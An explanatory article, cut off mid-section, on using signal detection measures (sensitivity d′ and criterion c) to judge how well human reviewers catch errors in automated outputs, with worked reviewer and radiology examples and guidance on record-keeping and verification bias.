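# Signal detection analysis of human reviewers of algorithmic outputs

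## Why approval rates and accuracy do not show whether a reviewer detects errors

Signal detection analysis measures how well people tell two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is uncertain, in this case automated outputs that contain an error and outputs that do not. A reviewer is anyone who approves or rejects these outputs, such as a caseworker who confirms or cancels a benefit decision proposed by software, or a radiologist who accepts or corrects a machine's reading of a scan. The analysis yields two numbers for each reviewer. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "dee-prime") measures how well the reviewer separates wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion (c) measures how suspicious an output has to look before the reviewer rejects it. A reviewer can approve wrong outputs because they cannot recognise the errors, or because they approve too readily despite recognising errors fairly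 well.

Lawmakers and organisations rely on reviewers to stop automated errors before they do harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14*) requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard, override or reverse an output. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

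Article 14 requires effective oversight but specifies no measure of it, and effectiveness is hard to assume. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but one that easily fails because people may miss an inaccurate output or not intervene effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that people also override accurate outputs when they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

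The most readily available figure is the override rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer rejects. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations in *Human review* to log every override and the reasons for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives override frequency and error detection rate as examples of performance indicators in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

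A very low override rate can suggest rubber-stamping. The UK regulator has advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition is essential because a good reviewer of an accurate system will also agree routinely. If the system is wrong once in a hundred outputs, a flawless reviewer approves the other ninety-nine. A high override rate is not reassuring in itself either, because a reviewer can reject many outputs and pick the wrong ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate need not mean desirable oversight, and recommends qualitative reviews of cases alongside the rates.

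Even when everyone agrees that reviewers override too seldom, the override rate does not show why. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers had the authority to change the result. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) reports that advisers were hindered by heavy workloads, too little training, outputs displayed so that they could hardly judge whether they fitted the person, and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides. The log records an approval both when poor training or an unhelpful display keeps an adviser from recognising a wrong classification and when a manager's prohibition keeps an adviser from changing one they have recognised.

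### From radar to reviewers

Psychologists faced the same problem in the laboratory. Suppose a listener must say on each trial whether a faint tone was present in a burst of noise. A listener who says "yes" at the slightest suspicion will catch nearly every tone, so nobody can tell from the catches alone whether the listener has keen hearing or is just eager to say "yes". Psychologists can identify the eager listener by counting how often they say "yes" when there is only noise.

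The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea behind signal detection theory from radar experts of the Second World War and adapted it to human decisions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors. Their colleague Spike Tanner worked with Swets and a graduate student, David Green, to apply the theory to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. The theory was later used in medical diagnosis, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for errors in AI outputs.

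Signal detection theory applies most directly to error detection, in which a reviewer sees a series of outputs and decides whether to let each one stand. It does not fit every kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection from handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.

### The four outcomes of a review

In signal detection theory, the signal is what the observer is supposed to detect, which for a reviewer is a wrong output. The analysis also requires ground truth, an independent determination of whether each output was correct, because the reviewer's own verdict cannot be used to judge the reviewer. Each decision then has one of four outcomes.

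| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong output** | Hit | Miss |
| **Correct output** | False alarm | Correct approval |

Textbooks call the last cell "correct rejection", meaning that the observer rightly rejects the idea that a signal is present. The term would be confusing when applied to reviewers, since in that cell the reviewer has approved the output.

Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-approval rate is 1 − F, so H and F fully describe how often the reviewer approves or rejects each kind of output.

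Neither rate alone is enough to show whether a reviewer detects errors. The "error detection rate" in the EDPS checklist is most naturally read as a hit rate, and a reviewer who rejects every output has a hit rate of 100%.

### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that every output seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree, and that this apparent wrongness varies along a single scale. A date that does not match the file raises it, and so does an income figure that seems too high for the job. Because correct outputs sometimes look odd and wrong ones sometimes look ordinary, each kind has a distribution of apparent wrongness.

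In the simplest version of the model, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out for visual perception, both distributions are bell curves of the same width. The curves overlap, and the one for wrong outputs sits further to the right. The reviewer picks a threshold on the scale, rejects any output that looks more wrong than that, and approves the rest. The four outcomes then correspond to areas under the curves, as *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains. The area under the wrong-output curve beyond the threshold is the hit rate, and the area under the correct-output curve beyond it is the false-alarm rate.

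A reviewer who becomes stricter moves the threshold to the left. More wrong outputs then fall to the right of it, but so do more correct ones, so H and F both rise. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold can separate all the wrong outputs from all the correct ones. H can rise without F rising only if the curves move apart, which requires the reviewer to get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, perhaps with better information or more knowledge of the subject.

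Recovering the curves from the two observed rates requires the z-score. For any share p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that share of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.02) is about −2.05.

Put the centre of the correct-output curve at 0 and measure everything in standard deviations. The centre of the wrong-output curve then lies at a distance d′, and the threshold at some point k. F is the area of the first curve to the right of k, which gives k = −z(F). H is the area of the second curve to the right of k, and since that curve has its centre at d′, k − d′ = −z(H). Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

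**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide, and the reviewer's decisions are unrelated to whether an output is wrong. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 whose threshold is halfway between the centres rejects 69% of wrong outputs and 31% of correct ones. With the threshold still halfway, the figures are 84% and 16% at a d′ of 2, and 93% and 7% at a d′ of 3.

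The halfway point, d′/2, also serves as the zero mark for the criterion. There the curves cross, and an output is equally likely to produce that degree of apparent wrongness whether it is wrong or correct. The criterion is the distance from this point to the threshold, k − d′/2, and substituting the expressions for k and d′ gives

**c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

These are the standard formulas. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue*, for example, uses both to study tired people picking out targets and notes that the two factors can affect accuracy independently.

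### Which way the sign points

A positive c means the threshold lies to the right of the halfway point, so the reviewer leans towards approval, while a negative c means the reviewer leans towards rejection. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases in distinct cortical areas*, a study of perception, a positive c indicates a bias towards answering "no". For a reviewer, "no" means "no error", which is an approval.

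Psychologists call a positive c "conservative" because the observer is slow to report a signal, but in an office the word would probably describe a reviewer who rejects more outputs. Some researchers also treat the correct output as the signal and its approval as the hit, which gives the same d′ for the same decisions but reverses the sign of c. Below, the signal is a wrong output, a hit is its rejection, and a positive c means a tendency to approve. Figures from studies that used another convention have been converted and are marked as such.

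"Approval bias" only means that c is positive. Whether it is a fault depends on how often the system errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Three reviewers

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, a system error rate of 10%. Three reviewers, A, B and C, each check all of them. Accuracy in the table is the number of wrong outputs rejected plus the number of correct outputs approved, divided by 1,000.

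| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | Override rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 18 | 5.8% | 92.2% | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| B | 6 | 52 | 5.8% | 85.4% | 0.02 | 1.56 |
| C | 82 | 166 | 24.8% | 81.6% | 1.81 | −0.01 |

For A, H is 40/100 = 0.40 and F is 18/900 = 0.02. The z-scores are −0.25 and −2.05. Their difference gives a d′ of 1.80, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a c of 1.15.

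A and B reject 58 outputs each, so a manager who looked only at override rates could not tell them apart. But B rejects 6% of the wrong outputs and just under 6% of the correct ones, which is about what would happen if B chose 58 outputs at random. Of the 942 outputs that B approves, 94 (10%) are wrong, the same proportion as before review. Of the 942 that A approves, 60 (6.4%) are wrong. In principle, all 58 rejected outputs could have been wrong, or all could have been correct. If p is the system error rate, the override rate is pH + (1 − p)F, so H and F cannot be determined from the override rate alone.

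Accuracy correctly ranks A above B, but it misranks C. A and C have practically the same sensitivity, meaning they distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones equally well, but C's threshold is almost exactly at the halfway point, while A's is far to the right of it. C therefore catches 82 errors to A's 40, yet is more than ten percentage points less accurate. C is also less accurate than B, who cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all, and falls below the 90% that anyone could reach by approving all 1,000 outputs unread.

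Compared with approving everything, each rejection of a wrong output adds one right decision, and each rejection of a correct output removes one. A reviewer therefore beats the 90% accuracy of approving everything only if more than half of their rejections are of wrong outputs. Wrong outputs made up 40 of A's 58 rejections and 82 of C's 248. Because there are nine correct outputs for every wrong one, accuracy mostly reflects how rarely a reviewer rejects correct outputs.

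Whether C is a better reviewer than A depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. C catches 42 more errors than A but also rejects 148 more correct outputs. If a missed error means that a family loses its benefits, and a needless rejection takes up ten minutes of a colleague's time, most people would probably want C. If each rejection delays an urgent treatment, they might well prefer A. Accuracy counts both mistakes as equally bad, which is a strange assumption in most of the settings where organisations employ reviewers.

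Separating sensitivity from threshold matters most when someone wants to improve reviewers' performance. A and B both have a strongly positive c, so a supervisor might tell both to reject more outputs. Moving A's threshold to the halfway point would make A perform much as C does. The same change would make B reject about half of all outputs, about 50 wrong ones and 450 correct ones, and about 10% of the outputs B approved would still be wrong.

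The override rate and accuracy also change when the system's error rate changes, even if the reviewer's behavior does not. Suppose the system deteriorates until 20% of its outputs are wrong, while A still rejects 40% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones. A's override rate rises from 5.8% to 9.6% and A's accuracy drops from 92.2% to 86.4%, so A could appear either more vigilant or more careless. A's d′ and c stay at 1.80 and 1.15 because they are calculated from H and F, the shares of wrong and correct outputs that A rejects, which do not depend on how many outputs of each kind there are.

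## Deciding what counts as the signal

A radiologist reviewing an AI system's reading of a scan might be looking for a tumour or for a mistake by the system. An analyst can treat either the tumour or the mistake as the signal, and this choice changes the values of d′ and c calculated from the same decisions.

With the condition as the signal, a hit is a tumour that the radiologist reports, whether or not the system flagged it.

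| Scan | System's verdict | Radiologist's verdict | Error as signal | Condition as signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | "Clear" | "Tumour" | Hit | Hit |
| Tumour | "Clear" | "Clear" | Miss | Miss |
| Healthy | "Clear" | "Tumour" | False alarm | False alarm |
| Healthy | "Clear" | "Clear" | Correct approval | Correct negative |
| Tumour | "Tumour" | "Tumour" | Correct approval | Hit |
| Tumour | "Tumour" | "Clear" | False alarm | Miss |
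| Healthy | "Tumour" | "Tumour" | Miss | False alarm |
| Healthy | "Tumour" | "Clear" | Hit | Correct negative |

The two codings match whenever the system's verdict is "clear" and differ whenever it is "tumour".

Suppose the system flags 84% of tumours and 16% of healthy scans, which is a d′ of 2, and a radiologist copies every verdict. If the tumour is the signal, the radiologist also has a d′ of 2 and looks competent. If the system's error is the signal, the radiologist's hit and false-alarm rates are both zero, because the radiologist never rejects a verdict. A hospital should use the tumour as the signal to measure how good its final diagnoses are, as experiments on computer-aided cancer detection commonly do, and the error to measure whether the radiologist catches the system's mistakes.

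Langer and colleagues argue that the signal should be an error in the system's output. They reason that human oversight can reduce a system's risks only if people reliably detect its errors, so researchers should study what makes people better at detecting errors and what makes them more inclined to report them. This definition also works for more kinds of output. A tumour is either present or absent, but the Polish employment algorithm sorted people into three categories, and other systems produce sums of money or paragraphs of text. All of these outputs can be wrong, even when there is no single condition to find.

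### Unfair outputs

Langer and colleagues use "error" to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They regard applying signal detection analysis to inaccuracy as straightforward, but an analyst who wants to study unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, there is no ground truth for determining whether an approval was a miss.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss an example from Langer and colleagues. Ten women and ten men apply for a job, and a system invites three of the women and four of the men to interview. The women's selection rate (0.30) is 75% of the men's (0.40). If the standard requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, the selection is unfair and a reviewer who approves it has missed an error. If the standard instead requires the system to invite the same share of qualified candidates from each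 group, and the seven people invited were the only qualified candidates, the selection is fair and the same approval is correct.

The analyst must choose a fairness standard, because fairness has multiple definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). The reviewer must also know which standard applies. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether an overseer at the organisation using a system is bound by the fairness standard of the company that supplied it. If the analyst scores decisions by the supplier's standard, a reviewer who applies a different one will have a low d′, even if they apply it perfectly.

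Under a group standard, the reviewer also has to judge a batch of candidates as a single "output", because nobody can compute a selection rate from one candidate. If each batch contains 20 candidates, 1,000 candidates provide only 50 decisions to analyse. Gaube and colleagues accordingly treat monitoring group fairness as longer-term oversight, which relies on data aggregated over days or weeks. The batches also need to be large enough that one candidate's result doesn't determine whether the standard is met. In the hiring example, one more invitation to a woman would have made the two rates equal.

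### The contingent criterion model

Many studies of people working with automated aids treat the condition as the signal. To compare them with studies of error detection, an analyst needs a model of how a person combines the aid's output with their own impression of the case.

Robinson and Sorkin proposed a model in 1985 that Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe as the most common account of how people use yes-or-no aids. The aid gives its verdict first. The person then examines the case and sets a threshold, called the contingent criterion, that depends on the verdict. A radiologist needs less evidence to diagnose a tumour if the aid has reported one, and more if the aid has called the scan clear. In the model, the verdict changes only this threshold and doesn't affect how well the radiologist can tell scans with tumours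 from scans without them.

How far the threshold should move depends on how informative the verdict is. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and let p be the probability of a tumour given the verdict. The best threshold is then the point where the evidence is (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a scan with a tumour as from a healthy one. If a "tumour" verdict is right 84% of the time, this ratio is 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19, and the radiologist should diagnose a tumour even when the scan itself looks somewhat more like a healthy one. If the verdict is uninformative and tumours are as common as healthy scans, the ratio is 1 and the threshold should stay where it was.

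In the studies that Bartlett and McCarley review, people move their thresholds in the direction of the aid's verdict, but usually by less than they should under the model. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this a "sluggish" contingent cutoff strategy.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured the movement directly. Sixty students played factory quality inspectors. The items they inspected were shown as rectangles, and defective items tended to be longer than intact ones. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict on each item. The researchers varied the overlap between the two length distributions to control how well participants could do the task unaided, and tested each participant with a weak aid (d′ = 1) and a strong one (d′ = 2.3).

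| Participants' own d′ | Aid's d′ | Best gap between the two thresholds | Average gap observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Douer and Meyer measure trust by the gap, in standard deviations, between the thresholds a person uses after each of the aid's two verdicts. A person who ignores the aid uses the same threshold after both. The largest shortfall occurred when weak inspectors had the strong aid. Their aided d′ was 2.0, so they would have done better to copy the aid, whose d′ was 2.3.

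The participants clicked "Accept" or "Reject", but the buttons referred to the item, so clicking "Reject" after a red light meant agreeing with the system. Recoding such data as reviews of the system's outputs therefore requires both the system's verdict and the participant's response.

### From diagnosis to approval

The model can be used to work out what a person's diagnostic behaviour looks like when the error is the signal. Let D be the task sensitivity, the d′ with which the radiologist separates scans with tumours from healthy scans. If the scale of evidence for a tumour has its zero halfway between the two curves, healthy scans are centred at −D/2 and scans with tumours at +D/2. A radiologist with no bias of their own starts with a threshold of zero and shifts it by δ (delta) in favour of the aid's verdict, to −δ after "tumour" and to +δ after "clear".

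Take the "tumour" verdicts first. Such a verdict is wrong if the scan is healthy, and the radiologist rejects it if the evidence falls below −δ. H is therefore the share of the healthy curve to the left of −δ, and F is the share of the tumour curve to the left of the same point. Measured from the centre of each curve,

z(H) = −δ + D/2

z(F) = −δ − D/2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives D, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives δ. Hence

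**d′ = D and c = δ**

After a "clear" verdict, the output is wrong if the scan contains a tumour, and the radiologist rejects it if the evidence lies above +δ. This mirrors the case of a "tumour" verdict, so the distances, H and F are the same.

For a radiologist with D = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.25, so the radiologist rejects about 60% of wrong verdicts and 11% of correct ones. The approval bias of 0.5 is the distance the verdict moved the threshold.

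The next table varies δ for the same radiologist using the system described earlier, which flags 84% of tumours and 16% of healthy scans. The last column gives the d′ of the radiologist's final diagnoses, with the tumour as the signal.

| δ | H | F | d′ (error as signal) | c (error as signal) | d′ of final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.05 |
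| 1.11 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 2.27 |
| 2.00 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

The last column shows the radiologist's average detection rate across the system's verdicts, weighted by how often the system gives each verdict for scans with tumours, and the equivalent average for healthy scans.

The radiologist's ability to recognise a wrong verdict is the same in every row, yet the d′ of the final diagnoses ranges from 1.50 to 2.27. When the condition is the signal, a change in willingness to follow the aid appears as a change in sensitivity. Diagnoses are best at δ = 1.11, where the radiologist approves almost two-thirds of the system's mistakes. This δ is best only if both kinds of mistake are equally serious and half the scans contain tumours, but it shows that some approval bias can be sensible when the aid is good.

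### A reviewer who leans towards one diagnosis

So far the radiologist has had no preference between the two diagnoses, but many people have one. A radiologist who fears unnecessary biopsies may lean towards "clear", and one who fears missing a cancer may lean towards "tumour". Let b be the lean towards "clear", with a negative b meaning a lean towards "tumour". The threshold before any verdict is then at b instead of zero.

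The threshold is now at b − δ after a "tumour" verdict and at b + δ after a "clear" one. Repeating the derivation leaves d′ equal to D in both cases but gives two different criteria:

**after "tumour" verdicts, c = δ − b**

**after "clear" verdicts, c = δ + b**

The average of the two criteria is δ, and half the difference between them is b. An analyst who calculates the two criteria separately can therefore distinguish deference to the system from a preference for one diagnosis.

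Pooling the two kinds of verdict can be seriously misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans contain a tumour, and the system flags 40 of those and 95 of the 950 healthy scans. Two radiologists both have D = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, but one leans towards "clear" by 0.5 and the other towards "tumour" by 0.5.

| Lean | c after "tumour" | c after "clear" | Pooled H | Pooled F | Pooled d′ | Pooled c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
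| Towards "clear" | 0 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Towards "tumour" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The two radiologists are equally good at reading scans, but in the pooled analysis one looks excellent and the other poor. This is because 95 of the system's 105 wrong outputs are "tumour" verdicts, while 855 of its 895 correct outputs are "clear" verdicts. The pooled H therefore mostly reflects how readily a radiologist overturns "tumour", and the pooled F mostly reflects how readily they overturn "clear". A radiologist who tends to answer "clear" overturns many "tumour" verdicts and few "clear" ones, so the pooled analysis makes them look skilled at finding errors.

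The remedy is to analyse positive and negative verdicts separately, although there may be little data. In this example, only ten "clear" verdicts are wrong, so the hit rate for that group is based on ten decisions.

### Where the link breaks

The derivation assumes that, among scans of the same kind, the radiologist's impression is unrelated to whether the system got the scan right. This is often doubtful. A benign shadow that resembles a tumour may lead both to the same error. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that people's independent choices tended to resemble the AI's when the AI was wrong.

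If the reviewer and the system find the same cases hard, more of the system's wrong outputs look right to the reviewer. Suppose the radiologist with D = 1.5 and δ = 0.5 reviews the same system as before, but their evidence and the system's have a correlation of 0.5 across scans of the same kind. H then falls from 0.60 to 0.28 and F from 0.11 to 0.07. The measured d′ drops to 0.90 and c rises to 1.02.

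The radiologist still moves the threshold by only 0.5. The rest of the measured approval bias arises because the system's wrong verdicts fall on misleading scans. d′ and c still describe how this person performs on this system's errors, which may be what a manager needs to know. But they no longer measure the person's general diagnostic ability or deference, and they could be quite different for a system with other weaknesses.

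An analyst can look for shared difficulty by asking reviewers to judge the same cases without seeing the system's verdicts. The radiologist in this example would correctly judge about 83% of the scans that the system reads correctly and 50% of those it misreads. If the difficulties were unrelated, both figures would be 77%.

The link also depends on how the reviewer defers. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy in which people tend to agree with the aid will make their bias differ between its two verdicts, so this difference does not prove that they are moving a threshold. In the coin-flip model, for example, a person who disagrees with the aid accepts its verdict half the time, however strong the evidence is. A radiologist with D = 1.5 and no lean who followed this model would reject 39% of wrong verdicts and 11% of correct ones, assuming that the cases the radiologist finds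 hard are unrelated to those the aid finds hard. The measured d′ would be 0.92 and c would be 0.75. Deferring at random discards information about the case, so it lowers d′ as well as raising c.

Bartlett and McCarley tested people on images of blue and orange dots with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared seven models of collaboration, and the two least efficient came closest to the sensitivity people achieved. Equating d′ with diagnostic ability is therefore risky without evidence of how reviewers use an aid's verdicts.

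### All cases or only disagreements

In some experiments, people first judge a case without help, then see the system's output and make a final decision. The analyst can count every case, or only those where the person's first judgement differed from the output.

Suppose a system is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer working alone is right on three-quarters of the cases the system gets right and three-quarters of those it gets wrong. The reviewer therefore initially disagrees with 200 of the 800 correct outputs and 150 of the 200 wrong ones. After seeing the outputs, the reviewer keeps every answer that agrees with the system, 120 of the 150 that disagree with a wrong output, and 120 of the 200 that disagree with a correct one.

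| Count | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 120 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Disagreements only | 120 of 150 | 120 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.55 |

The same 1,000 decisions show a tendency to approve if the analyst counts every case, but a tendency to reject if the analyst counts only disagreements. In 650 cases, the reviewer had already reached the system's answer, so counting every case records these as approvals even though the reviewer did not defer to the system. In 50 of them, the system's output was wrong and the reviewer would have made the same error alone. In the other 350 cases, the reviewer disagreed with the system and kept their own view 240 times.

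The values of d′ differ because they measure different abilities. Counting all cases includes the reviewer's skill at the task, which produces most of the agreement with correct outputs. Counting only cases where the reviewer's first judgement differed from the output measures whether the reviewer can tell when to defer, which is harder. Finding how many errors get past review requires the all-case count, while the disagreement count is better for checking whether people defer too much or too little. In ordinary review the reviewer sees the output from the start, so there is no first judgement to compare with it and only the all-case count is possible.

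### Converting published results

Berger and colleagues, who count only disagreements, treat following correct advice as the hit and following incorrect advice as the false alarm. Their hit rate is then 1 − F in the notation used here, and their false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), their sensitivity is

z(1 − F) − z(1 − H) = z(H) − z(F) = d′

and their criterion is

−½[z(1 − F) + z(1 − H)] = ½[z(H) + z(F)] = −c

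Results that take the condition as the signal need more than a change of sign, because the two codings match only after negative verdicts.

| What the study counts as a hit | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a wrong output | Keep | Keep |
| Accepting a correct output | Keep | Reverse the sign |
| Finding the condition, with results given separately for each verdict | Keep | Reverse after positive verdicts, keep after negative ones |
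| Finding the condition, with all verdicts pooled | Cannot be converted | Cannot be converted |

None of these conversions turns a result based only on disagreements into one that covers all cases. That requires knowing how many cases the person and the system agreed on from the start, counted separately for correct and wrong outputs, and what the person finally decided in those cases.

A study's description of its measures may not match how they were calculated. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to classify 80 faces as real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from humans, that was correct for half of the real faces and half of the synthetic ones. The researchers report an average d′ of 0.90 and an average c of −0.28, which they interpret as some ability to tell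 real faces from synthetic ones and a tendency to answer "real".

The paper's definitions do not fit that interpretation of c. Pearson and colleagues define a hit as a correct classification when the guidance is correct, and a false alarm as an incorrect classification when the guidance is incorrect. With only two possible answers, both mean that the person followed the guidance. The hit rate is therefore the share of correct guidance that people followed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect guidance they followed.

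The paper's other figures support this reading. On average, participants followed 30.3 of 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of 40 incorrect ones. Those averages give a d′ of 0.87 and a c of −0.26, close to the published values. An exact match is unlikely because the published values average individual participants' scores. Someone who answered "real" to every face would have followed 20 of the 40 pieces of each kind, which gives a c of exactly zero. The published c of −0.28 therefore shows a tendency to follow the guidance, not a tendency to answer "real", and under the convention used here it becomes an approval bias of +0.28.

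The published interpretation of d′ is better supported. The experimenters chose which faces received wrong guidance and swapped the assignments between groups of participants, so harder faces were not systematically given wrong guidance. Sensitivity to wrong guidance should therefore be close to sensitivity to synthetic faces, provided that people do not strongly favour either answer. An earlier group without guidance had classified 67% of faces correctly, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.88 for an unbiased observer.

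Rereading c also changes the meaning of another result. c was 0.26 higher for participants who said they had not used the guidance than for those who said they had always used it. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people who relied less on the guidance were less likely to call a face real. By the study's own definitions, however, the difference means that people who said they had not used the guidance followed it less often. Testing whether participants also leaned towards "real" would require separate criteria for the faces the guidance labelled "real" and those it labelled "synthetic".

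## Collecting decisions that can support the analysis

An organisation can calculate d′ and c only if it knows what the reviewer decided about each output and whether that output was wrong. An ordinary override log contains the decisions but usually not whether each output was wrong. A record that can support the analysis has five entries.

| What to record | Why the analysis needs it |
|---|---|
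| The output, including the system's verdict | Positive and negative verdicts may need separate analysis, and experts may have to re-examine disputed cases |
| The reviewer's decision, ideally with a confidence rating | Decisions supply the hits and false alarms, and ratings show how H and F would change at other thresholds |
| The reviewer's identity | Pooling strict and lenient reviewers distorts both measures |
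| Ground truth, set without knowledge of the decision | It sorts the decisions into the four outcomes |
| How the case came to be checked | It determines how much weight the case should have |

Some reviewers can edit an output as well as approve or reject it. If a caseworker changes a payment of €412 to €415, the analyst needs a rule for whether that counts as a rejection, and should set the rule before looking at the data.

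The checker who sets the ground truth should not know the reviewer's decision, because a checker swayed by it will make the reviewer look better. Reviewer A in the earlier example rejected 40 of 100 wrong outputs and 18 of 900 correct ones, for a d′ of 1.80. If an otherwise perfect checker adopts A's decision for one output in ten, A's measured d′ rises to 1.94.

The EDPS suggests asking operators, where time allows, to record their own decision before they see the system's. An analyst can then count disagreements separately and test whether the same cases are hard for both the reviewer and the system.

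### Checking only rejected outputs

A rejected output usually gets a second look because somebody has to replace it, while an approved output takes effect. If nobody checks approvals, every miss stays hidden. The organisation would learn that 40 of A's 58 rejections were justified, but not that 60 of the 942 outputs A approved were wrong, so it could calculate neither H nor F.

Checking a few approvals and then analysing only the checked cases can be misleading because the results look complete. Medical researchers call this distortion "verification bias". *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people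 who had a biopsy, the scan was abnormal for 91% of those with cancer and normal for 58% of those without it. Scaling the biopsy results up to all 100 abnormal and 400 normal scans changes these figures to 57% and 91%.

The same thing can happen to A. Suppose the organisation checks all 58 rejections and a random 94 of the 942 approvals, and finds that 6 of the 94 are wrong.

| Calculation | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | H | F | d′ | c |
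|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked cases only | 40 of 46 | 18 of 106 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 2.08 | −0.08 |
| Sampled approvals weighted | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.15 |

Without weighting, a reviewer who misses most errors appears to catch nearly all of them and to have no approval bias. Counting each sampled approval about ten times (942/94) corrects this, because each one represents about ten approvals. An organisation can also check risky outputs at a higher rate, as the EDPS recommends, if it weights each checked case by one divided by the probability that the case would be checked. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a cervical screening study in India, used this kind of weighting to make 670 women with biopsy results represent a cohort of 2,331.

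Corrections of this kind commonly assume that the decision to check a case depends only on the test result (Arifin and Yusof, 2025, *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*). For a reviewer's decisions, this means that a wrong approval is no more likely to be checked than a correct one. Random sampling guarantees this, but relying on appeals does not, because people appeal when they are wrongly refused benefits and hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment.

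Weighting removes the bias but magnifies the effect of chance. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies raises the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. They also found a published study with a corrected rate of 100% that a single missed case would have cut to 70%. In A's case, the sample of 94 approvals could easily have contained three wrong outputs, which would have given a d′ of 2.25, or nine, which would have given 1.54. The sample of approvals should therefore be large enough to include dozens of misses.

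### Showing reviewers only wrong outputs

Experimenters sometimes make every output wrong, so they can measure a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a human colleague or an AI grader, and the teachers entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

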